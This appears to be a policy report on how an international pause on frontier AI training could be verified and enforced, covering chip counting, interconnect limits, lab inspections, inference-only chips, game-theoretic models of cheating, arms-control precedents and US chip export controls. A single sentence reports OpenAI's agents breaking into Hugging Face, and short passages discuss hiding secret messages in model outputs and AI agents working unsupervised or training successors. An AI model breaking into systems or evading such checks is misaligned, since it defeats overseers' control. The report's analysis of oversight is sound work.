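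A census would have plenty of records to work from. Fithian notes that companies that buy $10 million worth of computers report it to the tax authorities, because they lose a large deduction if they don't. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes making the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records, comparing these with the declared data centres, and using satellite images and electricity data as a further check. All of this can be done with existing methods. But tax records are much better evidence about a private company than about a government that wants to hide its own chips, since the government runs the tax office. Sales records also don't show where chips go when smugglers resell them.

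Larger computing sites are harder for a government to hide. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, as calculated above, while one with 10,000 needs about 14, which a large factory might also use. The smaller site would take 19 months to complete a large frontier training run, and its owner would have to keep it secret throughout. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so China would struggle to divert enough chips to overtake the frontier without anyone noticing. By the same logic, China has more reason to worry about hidden American chips than the United States has to worry about hidden Chinese ones.

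*Is a pause enforceable*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, quotes a recent paper as conceding that inspectors couldn't fully rule out hidden facilities of even 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run facilities probably don't exist yet but may appear once governments decide that superintelligence matters to their security. If so, inspectors would face fewer hidden chips at the start of a treaty signed in 2027 than one signed in 2032.

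### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what it is doing. A moratorium would normally let companies keep running existing models, and the chips that run them can also train new ones.

Training a model requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data as they repeatedly combine their adjustments to its parameters. To answer users' questions, however, a small group of chips can hold a whole copy of the model and work almost independently of other groups. Inspectors could therefore limit the bandwidth between groups, which would cripple large-scale training and leave ordinary service mostly intact. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments on AI accelerators that support this. It also reports that a separate project has prototyped such a limit at the level of the server tray, a shelf holding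 a few chips.

A network tap intercepts the data passing in and out of a group of chips, so that inspectors can analyse it and confirm what the chips are doing. At least two groups have built prototypes. A tap can give more evidence than a bandwidth limit, but it also exposes more of the company's activity.

A determined cheat would disguise training as ordinary use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, asks what would be needed to prevent that, and gives three measures, any one of which might be enough with current algorithms:

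- Operators could prove that the declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computation or memory, which leaves too little for a hidden run.
- Inspectors could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a hidden run keeps losing its progress.
- They could recompute the outputs on trusted machines and compare the results, which would leave less than 0.01% of the outgoing data as a possible hiding place for secret messages.

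The post's author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing, its location and its division between training and inference among the things that inspectors can check now or in the near future. This doesn't quite contradict the post, because an honest operator can show inspectors how it divides its chips, while a government with its own engineers and a strong motive to lie would be much harder to check. Negotiators of a treaty between the United States and China have to assume they are dealing with such a government.

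Chips with built-in limits would reduce the need for visits. A chip might count its own operations, report its location, or stop working when its licence expires. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts 20 such mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and criticises policy proposals for relying on them without much engineering scrutiny. Built-in limits would also do little about the chips already in use. An owner who doesn't want a new restriction can refuse to update the firmware, as Scher and colleagues point out, and inspectors can't force the update unless they know where the chip is. A state could also attack the hardware directly, by extracting its secret keys or flipping bits with a laser. Built-in limits could plausibly supplement inspections in some years' time, but they don't justify doing without inspectors now.

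### Letting rivals into the laboratory

Whole-Lab Inspection, a proposal by Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, would skip most of this technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with broad physical access, including to the machines. They could question employees and would have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. Because a large company writes more than people can read, the inspectors might have AI agents search the records for possible violations.

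The proposal depends on the detailed records that AI companies already keep. According to Choussat and Khoja, most record employees' screens and keystrokes, and they save logs of experiments to track computing. An inspector who can read those logs would have little trouble finding a large forbidden training run at the company.

Inspectors could also enforce more detailed rules than any device on a chip could. A network tap may reveal that a company is training a model, but an inspector can read the training data and see whether it teaches medical diagnosis or hacking. Inspectors could also check how much computing the company gives its own AI agents, how long those agents work without supervision, and whether they are designing the next model. Governments could then allow safety training while banning the automation of AI research, a distinction that would be very difficult to enforce by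 counting computing operations.

Placing inspectors inside AI companies requires no new technology, and a domestic version may come first. On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed a federal law that would put independent assessors with employee-level access inside AI companies, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Admitting officials from a rival power is much harder politically, though they could use the same logins and reporting lines.

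Whole-Lab Inspection still requires a good count of the chips, because inspecting known laboratories doesn't reveal secret ones. Choussat and Khoja think the concentrated supply chain makes the chips easy to count. Their comparison with the Cold War, when American and Russian inspectors counted warheads on each other's bases, is a little too optimistic, because warheads are physical objects, while a company writes its own work logs and could keep a second set. If inspectors rely on the company's own AI agents to search its records, as Choussat and Khoja suggest they might, the company controls part of the inspection.

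One objection to inspections is that inspectors would learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja answer that a rival state can already steal most of them through bribed employees and cyberattacks, and that researchers take them along when they change jobs. That is probably true of many algorithms. But an official inspector could see the whole research programme in operation and ask questions about it, whereas a spy gets only fragments. Leaked secrets could also weaken the treaty. If an inspector took home a method that halved the cost of training, the inspector's own country would have a shorter breakout time. Bandwidth limits expose much less, because they use only information about the quantity of communication. A country that wants to learn more about its rival therefore has to reveal more to it.

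### Ending production of chips that can train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper. The world would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed for training, and designers could make them accept only models that had passed a safety standard. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years.

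The main advantage of a hardwired pause is a longer breakout time. Under MIRI's draft, a government that leaves the treaty still has its data centres and can begin training at once. After a completed hardwired pause, it would have to make new chips first, which could take years if the factories had changed over too. Inspectors would also have less to check at each data centre, because they could examine the type of chip and worry less about how it had been used. The restriction would be as effective against an AI system trying to train its own successor as against a human.

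At least one company, the start-up Taalas, has built a chip with a finished model permanently etched into the silicon. Its first product contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with eight billion parameters. *Hardwired*, an article on the newsletter AI Central, reports Taalas's claim that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Nobody had published an independent test. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 of these chips at the same density, so Taalas has shown that the idea works for a small model, but not that it works for a frontier model.

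Taalas's chip, which runs only one model, uses neither the fast stacked memory nor the advanced packaging that current AI chips require. If larger versions can do without them too, governments could close the production lines for both while companies continued to make chips for existing models. Companies have so far had little reason to buy a single-model chip because a better model usually appears within months, but a pause would remove that objection. Although the model is etched in silicon, the chip accepts small add-ons that modify the model's behaviour.

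The changeover would be the difficult period, because factories would need time to produce enough inference-only chips. Until then, governments would still have to register the old chips and check that they weren't being used for training. Fithian says the tools for this are still in development, but argues that they needn't be perfect because a serious violation would involve 100,000 chips for months. In Mint, the three Berkeley professors add that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete chip census, and that inspectors would have to monitor chip factories strictly. So in its first years, a hardwired pause would depend on the same chip count as MIRI's treaty.

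The professors would also allow "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. These sites would keep a lot of useful science going, but a host government that seized one would have the very chips that everyone else had given up, so their size and location would matter a great deal.

The working paper considers only a pause that the United States and China both want, provided each can verify the other's compliance. Fithian thinks that a country that openly refused to take part, whether the United States or China, could eventually build its own supply chain. Fithian also thinks that other governments could slow that country down a lot but would find it much harder to make it pause. China has come closest to building its own supply chain, though it can make only the second-best kind of lithography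 machine and still buys some components abroad.

### Better algorithms lower the danger line

All of these limits weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^24 operations when the treaty was signed would need only 3.7 × 10^22 three years later, a 27-fold drop. Reaching it with the 16 unmonitored chips would then take 27 days instead of two years.

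A hidden site would benefit in the same way. A run that needed 5 × 10^26 operations would now need less than 2 × 10^25, and 10,000 chips could finish it in three weeks instead of 19 months. To restore the original protection, governments would also have to divide the 16-chip limit by 27, which would bring it below one H100. Inspectors would have to track individual chips and eventually ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

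Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, by one estimate cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. A similar jump during a moratorium would give inspectors very little warning. A different way of building AI might need so few chips that counting them would no longer help.

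A moratorium would presumably slow all this down, but Scher and colleagues don't want to depend on that, so their draft treaty bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine the treaty's checks. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for inspectors to interview and intelligence services to monitor. In approved training runs above 10^22 operations, developers could use only techniques on an official whitelist. An unfamiliar method in one of those runs would be good evidence of illegal research.

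That catches a country that uses its secret research in a monitored data centre, but not one that keeps everything hidden. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that chip monitoring can't prevent a country from improving algorithms in a secret data centre and training with them there. The paper also considers classifiers that would detect forbidden research by reading everything people ask AI models and everything the models answer. This would be a lot of surveillance, and it would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all relevant chips, because a model needs so few of them to run. A whistleblower might be the best chance of discovering such a project, but there is no guarantee that there will be one.

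### Computing after pre-training

Companies now get a growing share of their progress after pre-training, by rewarding a model for solving problems or letting it use more computing power to reason before it answers. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws based on the size of the pre-training run relied on an assumption that developers had begun to abandon. A regulator might measure that run correctly and still misjudge what the model can do.

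MIRI's draft treaty deals with part of this by counting reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards its limits and setting the separate cap of 10^23 for existing models. But it doesn't limit how long a finished model can run on a problem. A company with a large monitored data centre could run thousands of copies of its best model for longer on each problem, and bandwidth limits wouldn't stop it, because the treaty allows the chips to be used this way.

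*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats control of training, post-training and inference as separate abilities that a government may need. If developers have already trained a dangerous model, banning further training doesn't make it safe, so governments have to control who runs it and for what. Scher and colleagues agree that their treaty should begin before such a model exists, since controls on inference would be more invasive. Since they wrote in November 2025, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, so negotiators could no longer assume that every existing model is safe to leave running.

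Published models make the gap harder to close, because 16 H100s have enough memory to run quite large ones. Under the draft, a group with that many chips could use a capable model for AI research all year without having to declare anything to the inspectors.

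## Would states keep to a ban, and how have earlier bans fared?

Inspectors can improve the chances of catching a cheat, but they can't guarantee it. Whether a government keeps to a ban anyway depends on what it hopes to gain by cheating and what it expects to lose if it is caught.

### When cheating pays

Let G be the gain from cheating without detection, P the penalty for a cheat that others detect, and d the chance of detection. A government that cheats gains G with probability 1 − d and loses P with probability d, so on average it gets (1 − d)G − dP. Compliance pays when that figure is negative, which works out as

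d > G/(G + P).

If the penalty is three times the gain (P = 3G), inspectors need just over a 25% chance of catching the cheat. If the gain is nine times the penalty (G = 9P), they need more than a 90% chance. A government hoping for lasting dominance is probably closer to the second case.

P should be the penalty the government expects. If the treaty sets a penalty of 3G but the government sees only an even chance that anyone will impose it, the expected penalty is 1.5G and the threshold rises to 40%.

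The formula also applies only if a government that cheats loses its gain when caught. A government that finishes training before anyone reacts keeps the model and gains G for certain, so complying is the better choice only if d is greater than G/P, the rougher rule given earlier. With P = 3G, that raises the threshold from a quarter to a third. With G = 9P, no detection rate is high enough, because even a certain penalty is smaller than the gain.

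Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of noticing a secret site. A large frontier training run would take 19 months on 10,000 chips, giving inspectors an 86% chance of noticing the site before the run ends. On 100,000 chips, the run would take two months and the chance would fall to 19%, though the larger site is easier to spot.

A detection rate high enough to deter a government from cheating may still be too low to stop one that cheats anyway. In the worked example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 32% chance of detection makes a secret advance a bad bet, but a government that tried it would succeed about 68% of the time. More monitoring is also needed as compute grows, and in the example the pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the pause to 32 months, while doubling it makes the pause not worth agreeing to at all. These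 dates depend on assumed payoffs and are too uncertain to plan around, but they fall well short of the five years that Plan A's pause is supposed to last.

### Would both sides rather stop?

The formula takes the gain from cheating as given, but researchers disagree about whether cheating brings any gain once the dangers of a race are counted.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In the model, exactly one country will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. The winner gets a benefit,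 A, and the other country gets a smaller one, B. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates and neglects safety. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which represents disasters such as loss of control or war.

A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and brings the cost c on itself and its rival. Take, for illustration, A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2. Accelerating then adds 0.3 × 80 = 24 to the expected prize, and a country's payoffs look like this:

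| Who races | Its payoff if c = 10 | Its payoff if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country | 74 | 44 |
| Both countries | 50 | 20 |
| Only the rival | 26 | −4 |

With c = 10, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does (74 against 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 against 26 if it races). This is the prisoner's dilemma of the RAND study's title. With c = 40, a country does better by holding back if its rival also holds back (60 against 44), so mutual restraint becomes stable. But if the rival races, racing is still better (20 against −4). The study therefore finds that racing is always the better choice only when the extra expected prize is bigger than the shared danger, c.

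*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the greater the military advantage superintelligence would bring, the more dangerous it is to race for it. People who want the United States to race usually assume that this advantage would be decisive. A system that could overcome nuclear-armed states would give those states good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of such a system would be catastrophic, and even if the developers kept control, a few people would have the means to overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears that the other will.

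They illustrate this with a payoff of 10 for each country if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The paper's printed table appears to swap these last two numbers, which contradicts the definition in the text.) A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so holding back is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. If the threshold is that low, a rather poor inspection system would be good enough. Katzke and Futerman think that strong enforcement would rarely be needed, because fear of the resulting conflict might be enough to stop countries from racing.

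The two models are similar despite their titles. In the RAND model, holding back lowers a country's expected prize by 24 points whatever its rival does, and avoids the loss c only if the rival also holds back. Holding back is therefore the better choice when q × c is greater than 24, where q is the probability that the rival holds back. A country that sets c at 40 has to be more than 60% confident that its rival will hold back, while one that sets c at 240 has to be more than 10% confident. The papers mostly disagree about the size of c, which nobody can measure.

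The two governments may also disagree about c. If one government puts c at 10 and the other at 40, the less worried government races, and the more worried one, knowing this, races as well. Abraham and colleagues list such differences among the limits of their model. The differences are a more serious problem for Katzke and Futerman, whose argument assumes rational governments that understand the danger. One of their examples also requires much more trust than 11%. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. The government regards both outcomes as the worst possible, so it builds. A treaty would change that decision only by making the government more than 90% confident that China will abstain.

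*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, starts from a harsher game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

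Repeated dealings normally help rivals to cooperate, because each can punish the other later. AGI weakens this threat, since whoever builds it ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore extend their model to many rounds, with a probability p in each that AGI doesn't arrive. If each country sticks to one strategy throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

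where C is what a country earns per round under mutual restraint and F is what it earns by racing alone. With c = 10, the square bracket is 14. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each round, restraint has to earn about 0.74 a round more than racing. At 50%, it has to earn 14 more. So a ban gets harder to keep as AGI gets closer.

In practice, a country that races would probably earn more in the meantime too, since its companies would have better products to sell. C − F would then be negative, and in a prisoner's dilemma restraint would fail. Abraham and colleagues propose that both countries agree that any breach ends the ban for good. If AGI is still distant, they can then keep to the ban as long as mutual restraint earns more per round than mutual racing. But the threat works only if they can detect a breach, so the ban needs inspectors even in this optimistic case.

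How much a government gains by breaking a ban first also depends on how quickly others can follow. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a ban based on verification can look fragile because a party can leave suddenly, but that the first to leave may gain less, presumably because everyone else can restart just as fast. This is a reason to leave the data centres standing, as MIRI's draft does, though it is less reassuring for a country with few chips than for the United States and China.

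### What MIRI's treaty would do about a breach

Scher and colleagues don't expect fear to be enough. Under their draft, a country that suspects a breach first asks the accused government to explain. That government has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council rules on it. The council can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware.

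The United States and China can each block the council's decisions, so the council is unlikely to rule against either. But the draft also lets any member act alone on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence or is about to. The target doesn't have to be a member. Except in an emergency, the member should first try trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If it attacks, it must publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the operation to seize territory or change a government. The council reviews the action afterwards.

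Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements usually don't state such threats openly. They state theirs because they think clarity deters better, and they justify it by the right of self-defence, which is a contested reading of the law. The weakest part is probably the promise by all members not to retaliate against a justified attack, since it is hard to imagine either nuclear power keeping that promise after the other bombed one of its data centres.

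Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had proposed much the same thing more bluntly in *Time* magazine in March 2023. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Katzke and Futerman quote the airstrike proposal as an example of the heavy enforcement they consider unnecessary.

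The website for Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), returns to the question in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*. The page's position is close to Katzke and Futerman's: governments that understand the danger would sign and comply to save their own lives. But a leader who believed that superintelligence offered a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might gamble on it. The page therefore keeps military force as a possible last step and calls for governments to announce this clearly in advance, so that nobody miscalculates. The argument depends on most of the great powers sharing the fear, because if only one or two did, they would be threatening a war that the rest of the world considered pointless.

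### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation believable. The best evidence came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to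 Britain.

The British and American governments raised the Soviet biological weapons programme mostly in private, partly because they didn't want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev or upset the nuclear arms talks. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit its sites, but the visits tapered off before the experts reached the main military laboratories, and nobody imposed a serious penalty.

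A superpower broke a ban on a huge scale for nearly two decades. In the formula, d was low and P was close to zero, so even a small G would have been enough to make cheating worthwhile. G may well have been small, because germ weapons were of doubtful use to a country that already had thousands of nuclear warheads.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said after defecting that he and his colleagues never believed the United States had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969, although it had. If his account is right, this was a trust dilemma in which cooperation failed because the Soviet side couldn't check whether the Americans had stopped, or didn't care to.

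### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stronger. Members must declare and destroy their stocks, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States and Russia, which had owned most of these stocks, let foreign inspectors watch the destruction.

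Syria hadn't joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, hit suburbs of Damascus in August 2013. They killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened airstrikes. Within weeks, under a plan that Russia negotiated with Washington, Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By the following June, foreign ships had carried away the last of the declared stock. The threat seems to have worked even though the US Congress looked likely to vote against the strikes.

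But Syria hadn't declared everything. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase in response. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW later blamed the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syria. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors began to get proper access to undeclared sites only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

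The inspectors had dealt well with the chemicals that Syria showed them, but badly with those it hid. To find hidden stocks, the convention lets any member demand a search of any site in another member's territory, known as a challenge inspection. No government demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments worried about being wrong and about inviting a similar demand in return.

Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in MIRI's draft treaty on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but changed the voting rule, which makes them harder to use. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, whereas MIRI's draft requires the council to agree unanimously to start one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version of the same treaty from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires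 only a majority of a 15-member council, which would at least stop an accused country from blocking an inspection by itself.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five of its members to have nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the nuclear sites of the members without weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 but didn't admit inspectors until 1992. Within months their samples showed that it had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite photographs suggested there were hidden waste sites, and in 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty.

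In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but instead agreed to provide fuel oil and two power reactors if North Korea froze its plutonium programme. The freeze held for about eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

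Inspection worked here, because the agency caught the discrepancy 14 years before the test. Other governments spent those years on talks, aid and threats, but none would risk war, the penalty North Korea feared most, because it could have destroyed much of Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. Governments facing a two-month AI breakout wouldn't have time for years of talks, aid and threats.

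North Korea also used the NPT's exit clause, which lets a member leave on three months' notice. It had suspended its 1993 notice one day before the notice took effect, so in 2003 it claimed it had only one day left to wait. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a stricter rule for AI. A country that wants to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines during that year, and accept that other countries could still use Protective Actions against it afterwards. A government that was leaving in order to race would surely keep its chips, but its refusal to give them up would be a clear warning to other countries.

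The NPT as a whole has done better than the North Korean case suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty isn't the only reason the number stayed low, since American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also helped. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea is the only country to have left. Those four nuclear states count as failures on the treaty's own terms, and a superintelligence ban would need a far better record because even one failure would be too many.

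### The 2015 Iran deal

Iran had hidden nuclear sites from the IAEA before 2015. That year it signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to cut its installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) by about two-thirds and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It could enrich only to 3.67%, enough for a power station but far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. Inspectors watched its declared sites continuously, and a dispute over access to any other site could last no more than 24 days. In return, Iran got relief from sanctions.

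The deal also prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. Any participant could complain of serious non-compliance, and the old UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member such as Britain could veto that vote, so Russia couldn't protect Iran. The drafters of an AI treaty could copy this "snapback", even for breaches by the United States or China, though both would have to agree to it first.

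The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal. Iran twice went slightly over its limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and corrected this both times. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. He objected that the deal's main limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then broke them one after another, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That September the Europeans brought back the UN sanctions.

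Inspections could not have stopped the United States from leaving the deal with Iran. The formula describes a government that cheats secretly and fears a penalty, but the United States left openly and had no penalty to fear. European governments wanted to keep the deal, but their companies stopped trading with Iran because they feared losing the American market more. Iran had complied and still lost the reward, and other governments will remember that when they are offered a similar bargain.

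The deal was easy to leave partly because the US Senate had never approved it as a treaty. Approval might not have saved it, since American presidents have withdrawn from treaties the Senate had approved, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. China would have to consider that any American president who signed an AI ban would leave office within eight years, and that a successor might have campaigned against it.

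### How far AI resembles these weapons

Syria, North Korea and Iran were weaker states under pressure from stronger ones. An AI moratorium would mainly have to restrain the United States and China, so the closest precedent is the Soviet Union. It was the only superpower among the four states that cheated or were suspected of cheating, and other governments did the least to punish it. The United States and the Soviet Union had more success limiting nuclear missiles, which both feared and could count. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

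Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, stress that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under an earlier missile treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from a permitted missile that looked the same from outside. No comparable test can show whether an AI model is dangerous. But AI does have a physical bottleneck in its chips, which, like centrifuges, are scarce and hard to make. Much of the nuclear record therefore applies to a ban that limits computing. A ban on research into better algorithms looks more like the biological convention, because a small team in an ordinary building can break it and a defector may be the only way to find out.

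Fujimoto and Benz also repeat three differences between nuclear weapons and AI that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that need a large industrial base, while AI is digital. Nuclear technology changed over decades, but AI may change considerably during negotiations.

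Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance often also see enough to help plan an attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this problem is worst for technology that looks alike in military and civilian use and is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Military AI in general fits both descriptions, so a ban on it would probably fail. Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to superintelligence and expect a ban to do better there, because such a project would need unusually large data centres and no economy can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet.

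That is a good argument for an early ban, but it weakens as the data centres that train the most capable models also come to serve millions of customers, and as armed forces adopt those models. Katzke and Futerman suggest that governments keep military AI out of the buildings where the largest training runs take place, so that inspectors could enter without learning much about the armed forces. This would cost little in a new data centre, but governments would have to decide before building it.

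## Can sanctions and export controls stop another country's AI programme?

A government that can't get a rival to sign a moratorium, or doubts that the rival would keep one, can still use its economic power to hold back the rival's AI programme. It can deny the rival the chips and machines the programme needs, or it can pressure the rival's leaders to give the programme up by hurting their economy. Denial can work even if the leaders never change their minds, but it fails if the rival can smuggle the goods, rent them or learn to make them. Pressure works only if it persuades the leaders, who may value the programme more than the lost trade. The United States has mostly used denial against China's AI companies and pressure against Iran's nuclear programme.

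### Chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred companies from selling China the fastest AI chips, or the machines to make them, without a licence. The rule covered a chip only if it was fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its banned A100 but exchanged data more slowly.

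A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange test and relied mainly on total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,400. Its lower processing power made it weak at training models, but its fast memory made it good at running them.

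Controls on chipmaking machines have been steadier. ASML has never had permission to sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to restrict some older equipment too. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (BIS, December 2024) added controls on the fast stacked memory that AI chips need.

Chip policy has reversed several times since then. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Trump administration refused to enforce. Trump's officials blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025, Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory.

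*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally replaced BIS's presumption of denial with case-by-case review in January. An exporter had to show that the sales wouldn't take factory capacity away from American customers. Its shipments of a chip to China and Macau also couldn't exceed half of its shipments of that chip for use in the United States, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026).

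Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If all the approved chips had reached one site, they could have completed a large frontier training run in about a week, at the rate used earlier for MIRI's treaty.

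Far fewer chips arrived than the US had approved. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it said that it had stopped shipping, without giving a reason.

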